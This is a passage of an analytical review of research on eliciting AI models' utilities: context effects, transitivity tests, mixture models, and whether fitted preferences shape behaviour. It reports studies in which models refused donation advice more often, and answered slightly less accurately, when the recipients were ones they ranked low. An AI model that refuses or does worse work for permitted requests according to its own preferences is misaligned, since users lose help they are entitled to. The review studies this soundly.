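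Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested a change to the prompt that doesn't assign the model a character. They asked models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with the models' answers to the bare question. In every condition the model could reason briefly before choosing. The five models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

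In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were largely factual, such as life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts produced different choices. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for factual traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

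A significant difference can be small, so the changes in rank are more informative. The researchers compared the average rank of seven countries in the "Global North", such as Switzerland and Japan, with that of eight in the "Global South", such as Kenya and Peru. Across contexts, the gap between the two groups changed by an average of 1.9 places on matters of taste, but only 0.4 on factual traits. All five models favoured the North more under the bare question than on average across the contexts. The bare question therefore doesn't measure a typical or context-free preference, at least for countries.

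A second experiment used the same kind of utility model as *Utility Engineering* on 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed the same in every context, but the order within categories changed considerably, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A high overall correlation can hide such changes.

Trhlik and colleagues fairly argue that the checks in *Utility Engineering* covered only incidental features of a prompt. Even the long software logs were unrelated to the choice that followed, so adding them tested whether irrelevant text disturbs the utilities, not whether a relevant purpose changes them. Trhlik and colleagues also repeated their own experiments with one-letter answers and found the same general patterns, so the reasoning step alone doesn't explain the effect of context.

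Their further conclusion, that models have different stances in different contexts instead of one set of values, is harder to establish. A writer might choose Peru for a travel video and Switzerland for an essay on government without changing any values, because each piece has to suit its audience. The video script also requires the model to speak as the user, which is close to giving it a character to play. To separate the text's purpose from the model's values, researchers could ask the model in each context which outcome suits the text and which it would prefer to be true.

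For someone deploying a model, the distinction may not matter much. If a news-writing system treats two groups differently, readers see the result whatever the cause. A developer who wants to predict that behaviour should measure it in news writing, because utilities from the bare question could fail to predict it, even if they accurately predict other choices in that format. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities for seven recent models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but all those choices came from the standard procedure.

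### The unstated baseline

The standard question also leaves each model to assume what the world was like before the news arrived, a limitation that Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. Models with the same values can therefore rank outcomes differently. Suppose two models both consider a world with a cure for cancer to be 3 units better than a world without one, and both give a kayak a utility of 1. If a model assigns probability q to the cure already existing, news of the cure adds 3(1 − q) to its expected utility. A model with q = 0 gains 3 and prefers the cure, while a model with q = 0.9 gains 0.3 and prefers the kayak.

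Few models will assume that cancer has been cured, but many outcomes on the list are ordinary news events, such as a US government shutdown or a rise in interest rates. A model's assumptions about these depend on when its training data ends. They can also vary within one model, because a different language or task may suggest a different country or date. This could explain some of the changes that Trhlik and colleagues attribute to context.

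Unstated baselines also complicate the finding that models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable. Models trained on similar text probably make similar assumptions about the present, which would make their utilities more similar even if their values differed. Mazeika and colleagues agree that a common baseline would strengthen this comparison in particular.

Adding "Nothing changes" to the list of outcomes would give the utilities a meaningful zero point, but that zero would still depend on each model's beliefs about the present. A researcher could address this more directly by stating the facts in the prompt. For example, they could fit the utilities once after telling the model that no cure for cancer exists, and again after telling it that one already does. If the model distinguishes its values from its beliefs, the utility of a cure should be much lower in the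 second case, while the utility of a kayak should stay about the same.

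## What do the list of outcomes and the utility model rule out in advance?

Even if a language model gave the same answers under every wording and in every context, its estimated utilities would cover only the outcomes the researchers listed and the preference patterns the utility model can express. The list and the utility model therefore set the hypothesis space, which is the set of preference patterns the study could find. More answers can only narrow down the possibilities within that space.

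### Two goals with the same ranking

Because *Utility Engineering* fits a separate utility for each outcome, the fit predicts nothing about an outcome that isn't on the list. A new outcome could go in any of 501 places in a ranking of 500 without contradicting the existing answers. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't check predictions about new outcomes, because those pairs contain only outcomes already on the list.

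This matters when inferring a goal from a ranking. Suppose one language model's goal is to reduce malaria deaths and another's is to reduce recorded malaria deaths. The table shows how four outcomes, and then a fifth, affect each goal.

| Outcome | Change in deaths per year | Change in recorded deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine prevents 100,000 malaria deaths a year | −100,000 | −100,000 |
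| Bed nets prevent 10,000 malaria deaths a year | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| You receive a ceramic coffee mug | 0 | 0 |
| A resistant strain kills 50,000 more people a year | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Added: clinics stop reporting 80,000 malaria deaths a year | 0 | −80,000 |

Both models rank the first four outcomes in the order shown, with the same distances between them, so even perfectly measured utilities for these four would be identical. The fifth outcome separates the models, because the one whose utilities depend on deaths ranks the bed nets above the missing reports, while the one whose utilities depend on records does the reverse.

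Active sampling can't add that fifth outcome, because it only chooses pairs from the list. The four original outcomes form six pairs, and both goals predict the same answer to each. Asking about any of these pairs, however often, therefore provides no expected information about which goal the model has. A good fit can't distinguish the goals either, since both would produce perfect held-out accuracy.

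A long and varied list excludes many explanations of a model's preferences, because few simple rules would rank kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid impacts the way GPT-4o does. But some of the published outcomes combine several things a model might care about. One is "The United States implements a national carbon tax to reduce greenhouse gas emissions." A high utility for this outcome could come from approval of the tax, of lower emissions, or of governments that act on climate change. Adding two outcomes to the list, a carbon tax that leaves emissions unchanged and a fall in emissions without a tax, would begin to separate these explanations.

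Some preferences can't be detected unless the list includes combinations of outcomes. In the exchange-rate experiment, each outcome saves people from a single country. The experiment can't detect a preference for spreading help evenly between countries, because no outcome saves, for example, ten people from each of two countries.

To learn why a model ranks outcomes as it does, a researcher could start from rival explanations and write outcomes for which they predict different rankings. This resembles active sampling, except that the researcher chooses outcomes instead of pairs. The method can only separate explanations that somebody has thought of.

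### Absolute moral rules

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of morality are awkward to express as real-valued utilities, such as deontological constraints, rules that forbid a kind of act whatever the benefits. They write that utilities can encode such rules only with infinite values, and conclude that utilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for a complete account of value.

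For a finite list of guaranteed outcomes, no infinite values are necessary. Someone who refuses to accept a murder for any benefit on the list just ranks every outcome with a murder below all the others, and ordinary numbers can represent that. The difficulty starts with lotteries. Let a coffee mug have a utility of 0, 500,000 dollars a utility of 1, and a murder a utility of −V. A lottery gives a murder with probability p and the money otherwise. A person who prefers the mug to this lottery must have

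$$(1-p) - pV < 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

V must be above 999 if p is one in a thousand, and above 999,999 if p is one in a million. Someone who rejects every such lottery, however small the risk, needs an infinite V. But then a 1% risk of murder and a 99% risk both have a utility of minus infinity, so the utility function treats them as equally bad, which few defenders of the rule would accept.

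Comparisons between the 500 outcomes on the main list can't distinguish an absolute rule against an outcome from a strong dislike of it. In both cases the outcome loses every comparison, so the size of the utility gap is unknown. Lotteries with a very small chance of that outcome would be a better test, provided the model's choices reflect the stated probabilities.

Many moral rules are also about what an agent does, while the standard question is about which state of the world a model would prefer. A doctor may refuse to kill one patient to save five others, yet hope, when she hears of an accident, that it killed one person rather than five. Her answers to the standard question would show this hope, but they would show her refusal only if the list included outcomes in which she does the killing.

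### A test for a single ordering

The utility model adds a restriction of its own, because it gives each outcome one average utility and so places all of them in one order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether any single order could explain a language model's answers. They used seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, and four tasks of 50 items each:

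- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, based on the Moral Machine experiment
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

They showed the models all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four prompts, and labeled the options with random letters. Two of the prompts also assigned the model a role, such as professional comedian.

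The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that usually chooses x over y and y over z must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For example, if it chooses a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time and the parrot over a mug 87% of the time, it must choose the kayak over the mug at least 87% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, the shortfall is 17 percentage points.

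Chawla and colleagues first rank the items by Borda count, which is the average share of answers an item wins against the others. They then average the shortfalls over all sets of three items taken in that order. Sampling error alone would produce some shortfalls. To account for this, they fit the non-decreasing curve that best relates choice probabilities to differences in Borda count, simulate 1,000 sets of answers from it, and check whether the real average shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

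In nearly every combination of model and task, the average shortfall was larger than a single ordering with the same kind of noise for every item would produce. The excess remained in separate tests for each prompt and each order of presentation. Its typical size ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092, or about nine percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine task.

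Holding the order fixed doesn't remove a position bias, though. In one of their conditions, the item with the lower list number always comes first, so a model that favours the first option also favours low-numbered items. Suppose the parrot is one unit of log-odds above the mug, the kayak is one unit above the parrot, and coming first adds one unit. If the mug is item 1, the kayak item 2 and the parrot item 3, the model chooses the kayak over the parrot 88% of the time, splits evenly between the parrot and the mug, and chooses the kayak over the mug 73% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 88% for that last pair, so the model fails the test even though it has a single underlying ordering of the items.

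Pooling both orders corrects this by changing the three choice probabilities to 69%, 69% and 84%, which satisfy the condition. The main test pools the orders, but it also pools the four prompts, and a model may well have different preferences when prompted to act as a comedian. A test that used one prompt and pooled both orders would exclude both explanations.

### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers combine several orderings, each consistent on its own. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose a third of a model's answers follow the order kayak over parrot over mug, another third follow parrot over mug over kayak, and the rest follow mug over kayak over parrot. Then the kayak beats the parrot, the parrot beats the mug, and the mug beats the kayak, each in two thirds of the answers. The overall preferences form a cycle, although none of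 the three orderings contains one.

Their mixture model has up to five components. Each component k has a weight π, its own Bradley–Terry scores θ, and a probability α of ignoring the scores and tossing a fair coin:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{xk} - \theta_{yk}) \right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The coin tosses allow for answers in which a model describes its choice as random, as happens with difficult moral questions.

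The effective number of components summarises the weights and is the exponential of their entropy. Two components with equal weights give 2, and two with weights of 90% and 10% give 1.38. Asterisks mark fits in which the estimation program didn't converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
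| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest figures are the least reliable. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the Moral Machine task is almost at the maximum of five, so the real number of orderings could be higher, or the extra components could be fitting some other kind of irregularity. Recovery was also weaker with five components in simulations, where the correlation between true and estimated scores was 0.95, compared with 1.00 for a single component. Most of the error was in the components with small weights. Recovery failed when the answers were mostly random and when many components had similar scores. Chawla and colleagues report faithful recovery for up to four components, but the simulations they describe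 used one, two, three and five.

The Moral Machine results are the easiest to interpret. Answers from human participants split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favors protecting doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The human components have a natural explanation, since different people gave the answers. For a language model, the components only describe its answers, and the researchers say they don't claim that the model contains corresponding mechanisms.

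A model can also produce several orderings without having several sets of values. The cities task has correct answers, yet four of the seven models had more than two effective components on it. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components ranked it third, close to New York, while the dominant one ranked it 41st. This is a factual mistake that appears in some answers and not in others. Inconsistent answers about the value of a carbon tax might also come from a mistake about what the tax would do.

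The number of components doesn't closely track the failures of transitivity either. A single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with coin tosses, so it can't account for any excess shortfall. Yet Gemma 4 31B has one effective component on the Moral Machine task and an excess of 0.033, and OLMo 3 7B has one on half-lives and an excess of 0.077, among the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture must cause the excess in these cases.

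### Outcomes with unequal variances

One candidate is already part of *Utility Engineering*, where Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues write that no single ordering can explain the answers under any model with independent, identically distributed noise. They list this Thurstonian model as an example, but its noise is independent and not identically distributed, because the variances can differ between outcomes.

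That difference can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a kayak could have a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a parrot 0.5 and 0.1, and a car 0 and 3. The choice probability depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread.

| Pair | Gap between means | Combined spread | Ratio | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over parrot | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 0.9998 |
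| Parrot over car | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Kayak over car | 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the kayak to be chosen over the car at least 99.98% of the time. It is chosen 63% of the time, about 37 percentage points too few. The choices still form no cycle, and a single ordering of the means predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs.

This shortfall would show up in the test with a realistic list. If the other 47 means are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and those outcomes have small variances, the kayak wins about 84% of its comparisons, the parrot 69% and the car 50%. The Borda order is then kayak, parrot, car, and the full 0.37 is included in the average. A Thurstonian model with a few outcomes like the car could therefore fail the test even if it described the language model perfectly.

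Manuela Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) states that the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy the strong condition. It also defines a moderate and a weak condition. The moderate condition requires x to beat z at least as often as the preferred option wins in the less lopsided of the other two pairs, while the weak one requires x to beat z at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the weak condition is ordinary transitivity applied to the more frequent choices.

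The Thurstonian model with unequal variances always satisfies the moderate condition. The gap between kayak and car is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the combined spread for kayak and car is at most the sum of the other two spreads, so the ratio of gap to spread for kayak over car can't be lower than the smaller of the other two ratios. In the table, the ratio for kayak over car is 0.33, and the smaller of the other two is 0.17.

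In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2024) prove a much more general result, covering all models in which the choice probability depends on the difference in utility divided by some measure of distance between the options. Whatever the measure, the only restriction these models place on choice probabilities is a slightly stricter form of the moderate condition. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists models with normally distributed utilities among the special cases, and He and Natenzon include those with correlated draws. So correlation, which Thurstone's general law allowed, can also lead to violations of the strong condition without any cycles.

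The appropriate test of *Utility Engineering* is therefore whether a model's answers violate the moderate condition more often than chance would explain. Chawla and colleagues list results for the strong condition and for a multiplicative measure of cycles, but not for the moderate condition. They already have answers for every pair, so they could run the test without new prompts.

### Cycles that would refute the model

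A true majority cycle would refute the Thurstonian model, because under the model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

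One cycle isn't enough to reject the model, since 50 items form 19,600 sets of three and near-ties will produce some cycles by chance. A researcher could fit the Thurstonian model to the same data, simulate answers from it, and compare the number of cycles in the simulated and real answers. If the real answers contained clearly more cycles, especially ones in which all three majorities were well above 50%, the researcher could reject the assumption of a single ordering.

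The result for GPT-4o hints at such an excess. If the means follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each pair gets 20 answers, about 0.5% of randomly drawn sets of three would form a cycle by accident, compared with the reported 2.5%. But Mazeika and colleagues don't explain how they counted cycles. If they drew the sets from pairs that the sampler had chosen, the near-ties would raise the rate considerably.

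Even a confirmed excess of cycles would not rule out every model that gives each outcome a single random utility. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses dice to illustrate how independent draws from different distributions can behave. If three three-sided dice have the faces 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The Thurstonian model excludes such cycles because it assumes normal distributions, which are symmetric. Researchers usually make this assumption for convenience.

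### What the mixture was compared with

To check that the mixture wasn't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four, and measured the squared error of its predicted choice probabilities on the fifth. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

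This is good evidence that a plain Bradley–Terry model leaves out something systematic, but the results for cities complicate the researchers' explanation that the mixture helps where the data contain several orderings. The researchers describe the cities results as close to a single ordering, yet they estimate 4.86 components for OLMo 3 7B and about 3 for two other models. If several orderings were behind those answers, the mixture should have predicted them noticeably better than the plain model did.

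The comparison included only two baselines, a single Bradley–Terry ordering with and without coin tosses. For 50 items, a single ordering has 49 free parameters and a five-component mixture has 254. A Thurstonian model with a variance for each item would have 98, and it can violate strong transitivity, which neither baseline can. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from items with wide spreads, such as Denver, which a variance would describe with fewer parameters.

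Yamasaki's isotonic model, which keeps one ordering but learns the curve from the data, would be another useful baseline. If a mixture's components rank outcomes in the same order but space them differently, their average curve isn't logistic, so the mixture can predict better than a single logistic model just because the logistic curve was wrong. If the isotonic model predicted as well as the mixture, the mixture's advantage would more likely come from the curve than from several orderings. Chawla and colleagues note that they can't separate several orderings from correlated noise, and that nobody has validated the components independently.

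Asking several questions in one conversation would test the idea of components more directly. If each answer comes from one of several orderings, and the same ordering applies throughout a conversation, answers within a conversation should be more consistent with each other than answers from separate conversations. The researcher would have to rule out the simpler explanation that the model makes its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

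*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that if researchers assume only moderate or weak transitivity instead of strong, they can't meaningfully estimate a full set of choice probabilities from partial data. *Utility Engineering* collects comparisons for about 7% of the pairs and predicts the rest, so it has to rely on a specific formula such as Thurstone's, which limits how accurate the predictions can be.

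### Pairs that the sampler overlooks

A sampler that relies on a single ordering can also hide the evidence for a second one. Suppose 60% of a language model's answers follow an ordering that places a carbon tax near the bottom, and 40% follow one that places it near the top. The tax then wins about 40% of its comparisons with kayaks, parrots and other outcomes in the middle. Each time most answers in such a comparison go against the tax, the fit moves it down. It settles where the answers split evenly, just above its place in the more common ordering.

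From then on, the sampler compares the tax mostly with outcomes near the bottom. It is unlikely to pair the tax with a much better outcome, because the gap between their fitted means is large. But those comparisons would be revealing, since the tax would win about 40% of them and the fitted utilities would probably predict hardly any wins. With 500 outcomes, only two of the roughly 36 pairs that include the tax come from the random starting graph. Pseudo-labels would worsen the problem by recording the missing comparisons as certain losses for the tax.

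Held-out accuracy wouldn't expose the problem even on random pairs, because the better outcome beats the tax 60% of the time and the fit usually predicts that majority correctly. Comparing predicted and observed choice probabilities on the same pairs would reveal it.

Testing transitivity requires answers to all three pairs in a set of three outcomes, and a sparse sample completes few of these sets. A random 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs would complete about 7,700 of the more than 20 million sets. The active sampler probably completes more, but mostly among outcomes with similar utilities, where all three choice probabilities are near 0.5 and 20 answers per pair are too few to detect a violation. A researcher could reserve some comparisons for complete sets drawn at random from the whole list. A thousand sets would take about 60,000 calls at 20 answers per pair, a third of what *Utility Engineering*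 used for each model.

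## Do models act on the utilities fitted to their choices?

A model that acts on its utilities should do more to bring about high-utility outcomes than low-utility ones. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save, and counting how often a model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so on over 60% of the questions, and the share rose with MMLU score. The opening figure of the conference version lists "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization" as a finding.

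A score of 60% is three times the 20% expected from random guessing among five paintings. It is also close to the 64% expected if a model preferred each painting to the next one down 73% of the time and its free answers followed the same Bradley–Terry scores. Because the model answers freely, a habit of answering "A" can't explain the score. But the model doesn't have to give anything up or do any work to save the painting, so its answer is still a stated preference and doesn't show that it would do either.

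### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests whether models work harder for outcomes with high utilities. For each of seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, the researchers fitted separate Thurstonian utilities to outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three groups, each outcome is that a number of lives are saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 Buddhists. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and within each religion, species or country they almost always rose with the number saved.

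The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems of technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

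The high-utility outcomes made no clear difference. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether anything could change the quality of the texts. In one comparison, both prompts promised funding for a children's hospital, but one also told the model not to produce "a default or merely adequate essay". In another, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. A third compared harmful causes, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, with a competition that promised nothing. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first condition in each row.

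| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

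The appeal for effort had a significant effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the texts longer and more varied in vocabulary, and a separate model rated them higher on qualities such as depth of argument. Of the 59 features tracked, 88% moved in the direction the judges favoured, compared with 52.5% for high-utility outcomes, which is about what chance would produce.

Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result. The models also didn't write better essays for high-utility outcomes than for the children's hospital without an appeal (48.6%).

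### How much the null result rules out

The overall result is consistent with at most a small average effect. The judges picked a better text in 46% of the 8,400 pairs, and the rest were ties. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the text for the high-utility outcome would be better in about 25 pairs out of 100, worse in 21 and tied in 54. An effect of that size would be about an eighth as large as the effect of telling the models to try harder.

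The results for individual models are much less precise. Each combination of model and task has 300 pairs, of which about 138 would have a winner. After correcting for 28 tests, the high-utility side would need to win about 64% of those for the result to be significant. A model could have a modest tendency to work harder for outcomes it ranks highly without reaching that threshold.

The comparison between high and low utilities also has a logical weakness, because an agent could care about the outcomes and still write equally good essays for both. An agent that wants to maximise its utilities and gives up nothing by writing better would write its best essay whether it could save one jellyfish or 60 pandas, since saving a jellyfish is still better than saving nothing.

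The appeal for effort helps to exclude this explanation. Both prompts in that comparison promised money for a children's hospital, but the appeal made the texts much better. An agent that valued the hospital would already have been writing as well as it could, so the appeal would have changed nothing. The models evidently could write better but didn't do so for the hospital's sake.

The models may have responded to the appeal because developers train them to follow instructions, not because it motivated them in a way that the outcomes didn't. "Try harder" is an instruction, while a sponsor's promise is background information. The model is also instructed in the essay prompt to focus solely on the essay topic, so it could value an outcome and still treat it as irrelevant to the writing.

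A better test would limit how much the model can do, so that putting more effort into one outcome leaves less for another. For example, a researcher could give a model a fixed number of words or tool calls to divide between two grant proposals, each tied to a different outcome, and check whether its fitted utilities predict the split.

Another objection is that the models may not believe the promise. When a reader raised this in response to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the reply was that harmful causes did affect quality in the same kind of prompt. The models also accepted the scenario in their written reasoning far more often than they expressed suspicion. The written reasoning is the better evidence. A model may have learned to avoid helping with bioweapons whether or not the request seems real, so its response to a harmful cause is weak evidence that it believes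 the sponsor exists.

The harmful causes also raise the possibility that models do worse work for outcomes they object to but no better work for outcomes they like. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the high-utility side won 57.3% of the time. The post finds that this result comes from the policy outcomes and attributes it to worse writing for low-utility policies. These policies include a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, whereas even the lowest-utility outcomes in the other three groups save someone.

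This is only one group of pairs out of ten, and Zhou and Ackerman found no significant trend within any single kind of outcome. But outside the policy group, the experiment mostly compares good outcomes with better ones, so it could hardly have shown such an effect there. Comparing each model's lowest-ranked policies with a competition with no promised outcome would test the idea directly.

Training models to do their best regardless of the reward could also hide an effect. The researchers tried their appeal for effort on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, and it didn't raise the scores. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, the models solved 57.7% of the problems for high-utility outcomes, 59.5% for low-utility ones and 57.3% with no incentive. Since even a direct appeal made no difference on these tests, the lack of an effect from high-utility outcomes is only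 weak evidence that utilities don't influence effort. The writing tasks are more informative because the quality of the texts could clearly change.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences elicited by the standard method "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". That is a reasonable conclusion about writing quality in these seven models. They also argue that seemingly misaligned preferences are likely not a safety concern. That doesn't follow, because a model can do harm without working harder. If it ranks people by nationality and a charity asks it how to divide a budget, the ranking could affect its advice even if it puts the same effort into every answer.

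### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) measured the preferences of five leading models, labelled A to E, among 72 possible recipients of donations. The published prompts conceal what kind of recipients these were. The models compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and the researchers calculated Elo scores from the choices. They then looked for the same preferences in the models' advice and performance in separate conversations.

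In the first test, a simulated user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients should get it. Models often refused to choose, so the researchers also counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. In the last test, the user needed help with yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark, and promised to donate the prize money to one of the recipients. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's preferences and its behaviour. Positive values mean that the model recommended preferred recipients more, refused less when they were involved, and answered more accurately when the money would go to them.

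| Model | Donation advice | Willingness to advise | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The correlations between preferences and advice are close to perfect, but the questions used to measure the two are nearly the same. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". A sensible adviser would recommend donating to the recipient it thought did the most good, so the result shows that the models' recommendations are consistent with their judgments, not that private preferences interfere with their advice.

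The similar format probably also increased the agreement. Preferences from pairwise questions matched pairwise donation advice more closely than they matched the same model's direct ranking of the recipients (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The correlations were 0.80 to 0.91 when the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients. That is still strong agreement, so a user who asked for advice would receive recommendations that follow the model's ranking.

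The refusals are more surprising because nobody asked the models to treat recipients differently. Models needed more attempts when a pair included less-preferred recipients, and the most when both ranked low. Their explanations also changed, with three of the models nearly always calling the choice a personal decision for preferred recipients but citing neutrality more often for the least-preferred ones. These differences could reflect the models' preferences, or a third factor could explain both the refusals and the low rankings. For example, a model may have learned to rate controversial recipients lower and also to avoid recommending them.

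The effects on accuracy were very small. Model C's accuracy was 88.9% for its least-preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most-preferred, or about one more correct answer per 150 questions. Such a small difference can still produce a correlation of 0.64 because averaging each recipient's accuracy over 9,427 questions removes most of the noise. Model D tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred more. By the researchers' threshold, this trend was not significant on the larger set of questions but was significant on a second, smaller set.

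The researchers found no effect of preferences on performance in two sets of harder tasks that required models to use tools like a web search or a command line. They compared each model's five most-preferred recipients with its five least-preferred ones on 53 tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 cybersecurity tasks from Cybench, repeating each combination five times. If every run were independent and models succeeded 80% of the time, this design could reliably detect differences of about four percentage points on GAIA and eight on Cybench. It would miss an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, and the researchers advise caution about these null results.

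Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Helpfulness training may override preferences when a user needs a task done, or the preferences may be learned associations that affect rankings but little else. The difference matters for safety because preferences that training suppresses could reappear in situations the training doesn't cover. Repeating the tests on versions of the same model with more and less helpfulness training would help distinguish between the two explanations.

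### Choosing a task and doing it well

Choices between tasks give stronger evidence that preferences affect behaviour. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models had to carry out the task they chose, so their preferences affected what they did next. The researchers compare this to experiments in which people receive the item they pick, which gives them a reason to choose honestly. Having to carry out the chosen task gives a language model such a reason only if it cares which task it does.

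*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated motivation with their choice of tasks and the quality of their work. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out the one they picked. When a model was offered the same pair twice and chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings made before a task also had a correlation of 0.33 with a judge model's assessment of the work.

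These are ratings of motivation, not utilities fitted to choices, and they may correlate with quality because models report more motivation for tasks they can do well. One of the low-rated tasks was to count from one to a billion, which no model could finish however motivated it was. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* similarly notes that such a rating may itself be a prediction of performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

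Nahum and colleagues also ran experiments that kept the task the same. Promising models 1,000 dollars for completing a task successfully made them more likely to choose it, but framings meant to motivate them didn't consistently improve their work. Telling a model that a task was meaningless reliably made its work worse. As in the writing experiment, discouraging messages lowered quality more easily than rewards raised it. The message about pointless effort may have worked as an instruction, though, since one version included the words "no point in trying hard".

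In a wellbeing study described in *Do bots feel bad?*, probes of a model's activations predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did (82.9% against 84.6%). *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides causal evidence. The researchers added a "preference vector" to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Varying the direction and strength of this change moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other benign.

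This is good evidence that something like a fitted utility controls the choice between tasks, but the experiment measured only which task the model chose, not how well it did the work. A researcher could combine this experiment with the writing competition by adding the vector to the words describing the sponsor's outcome. If this made the model choose that outcome but left the essay's quality unchanged, the vector would affect choices without acting as an incentive.

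### Costs, coins and games

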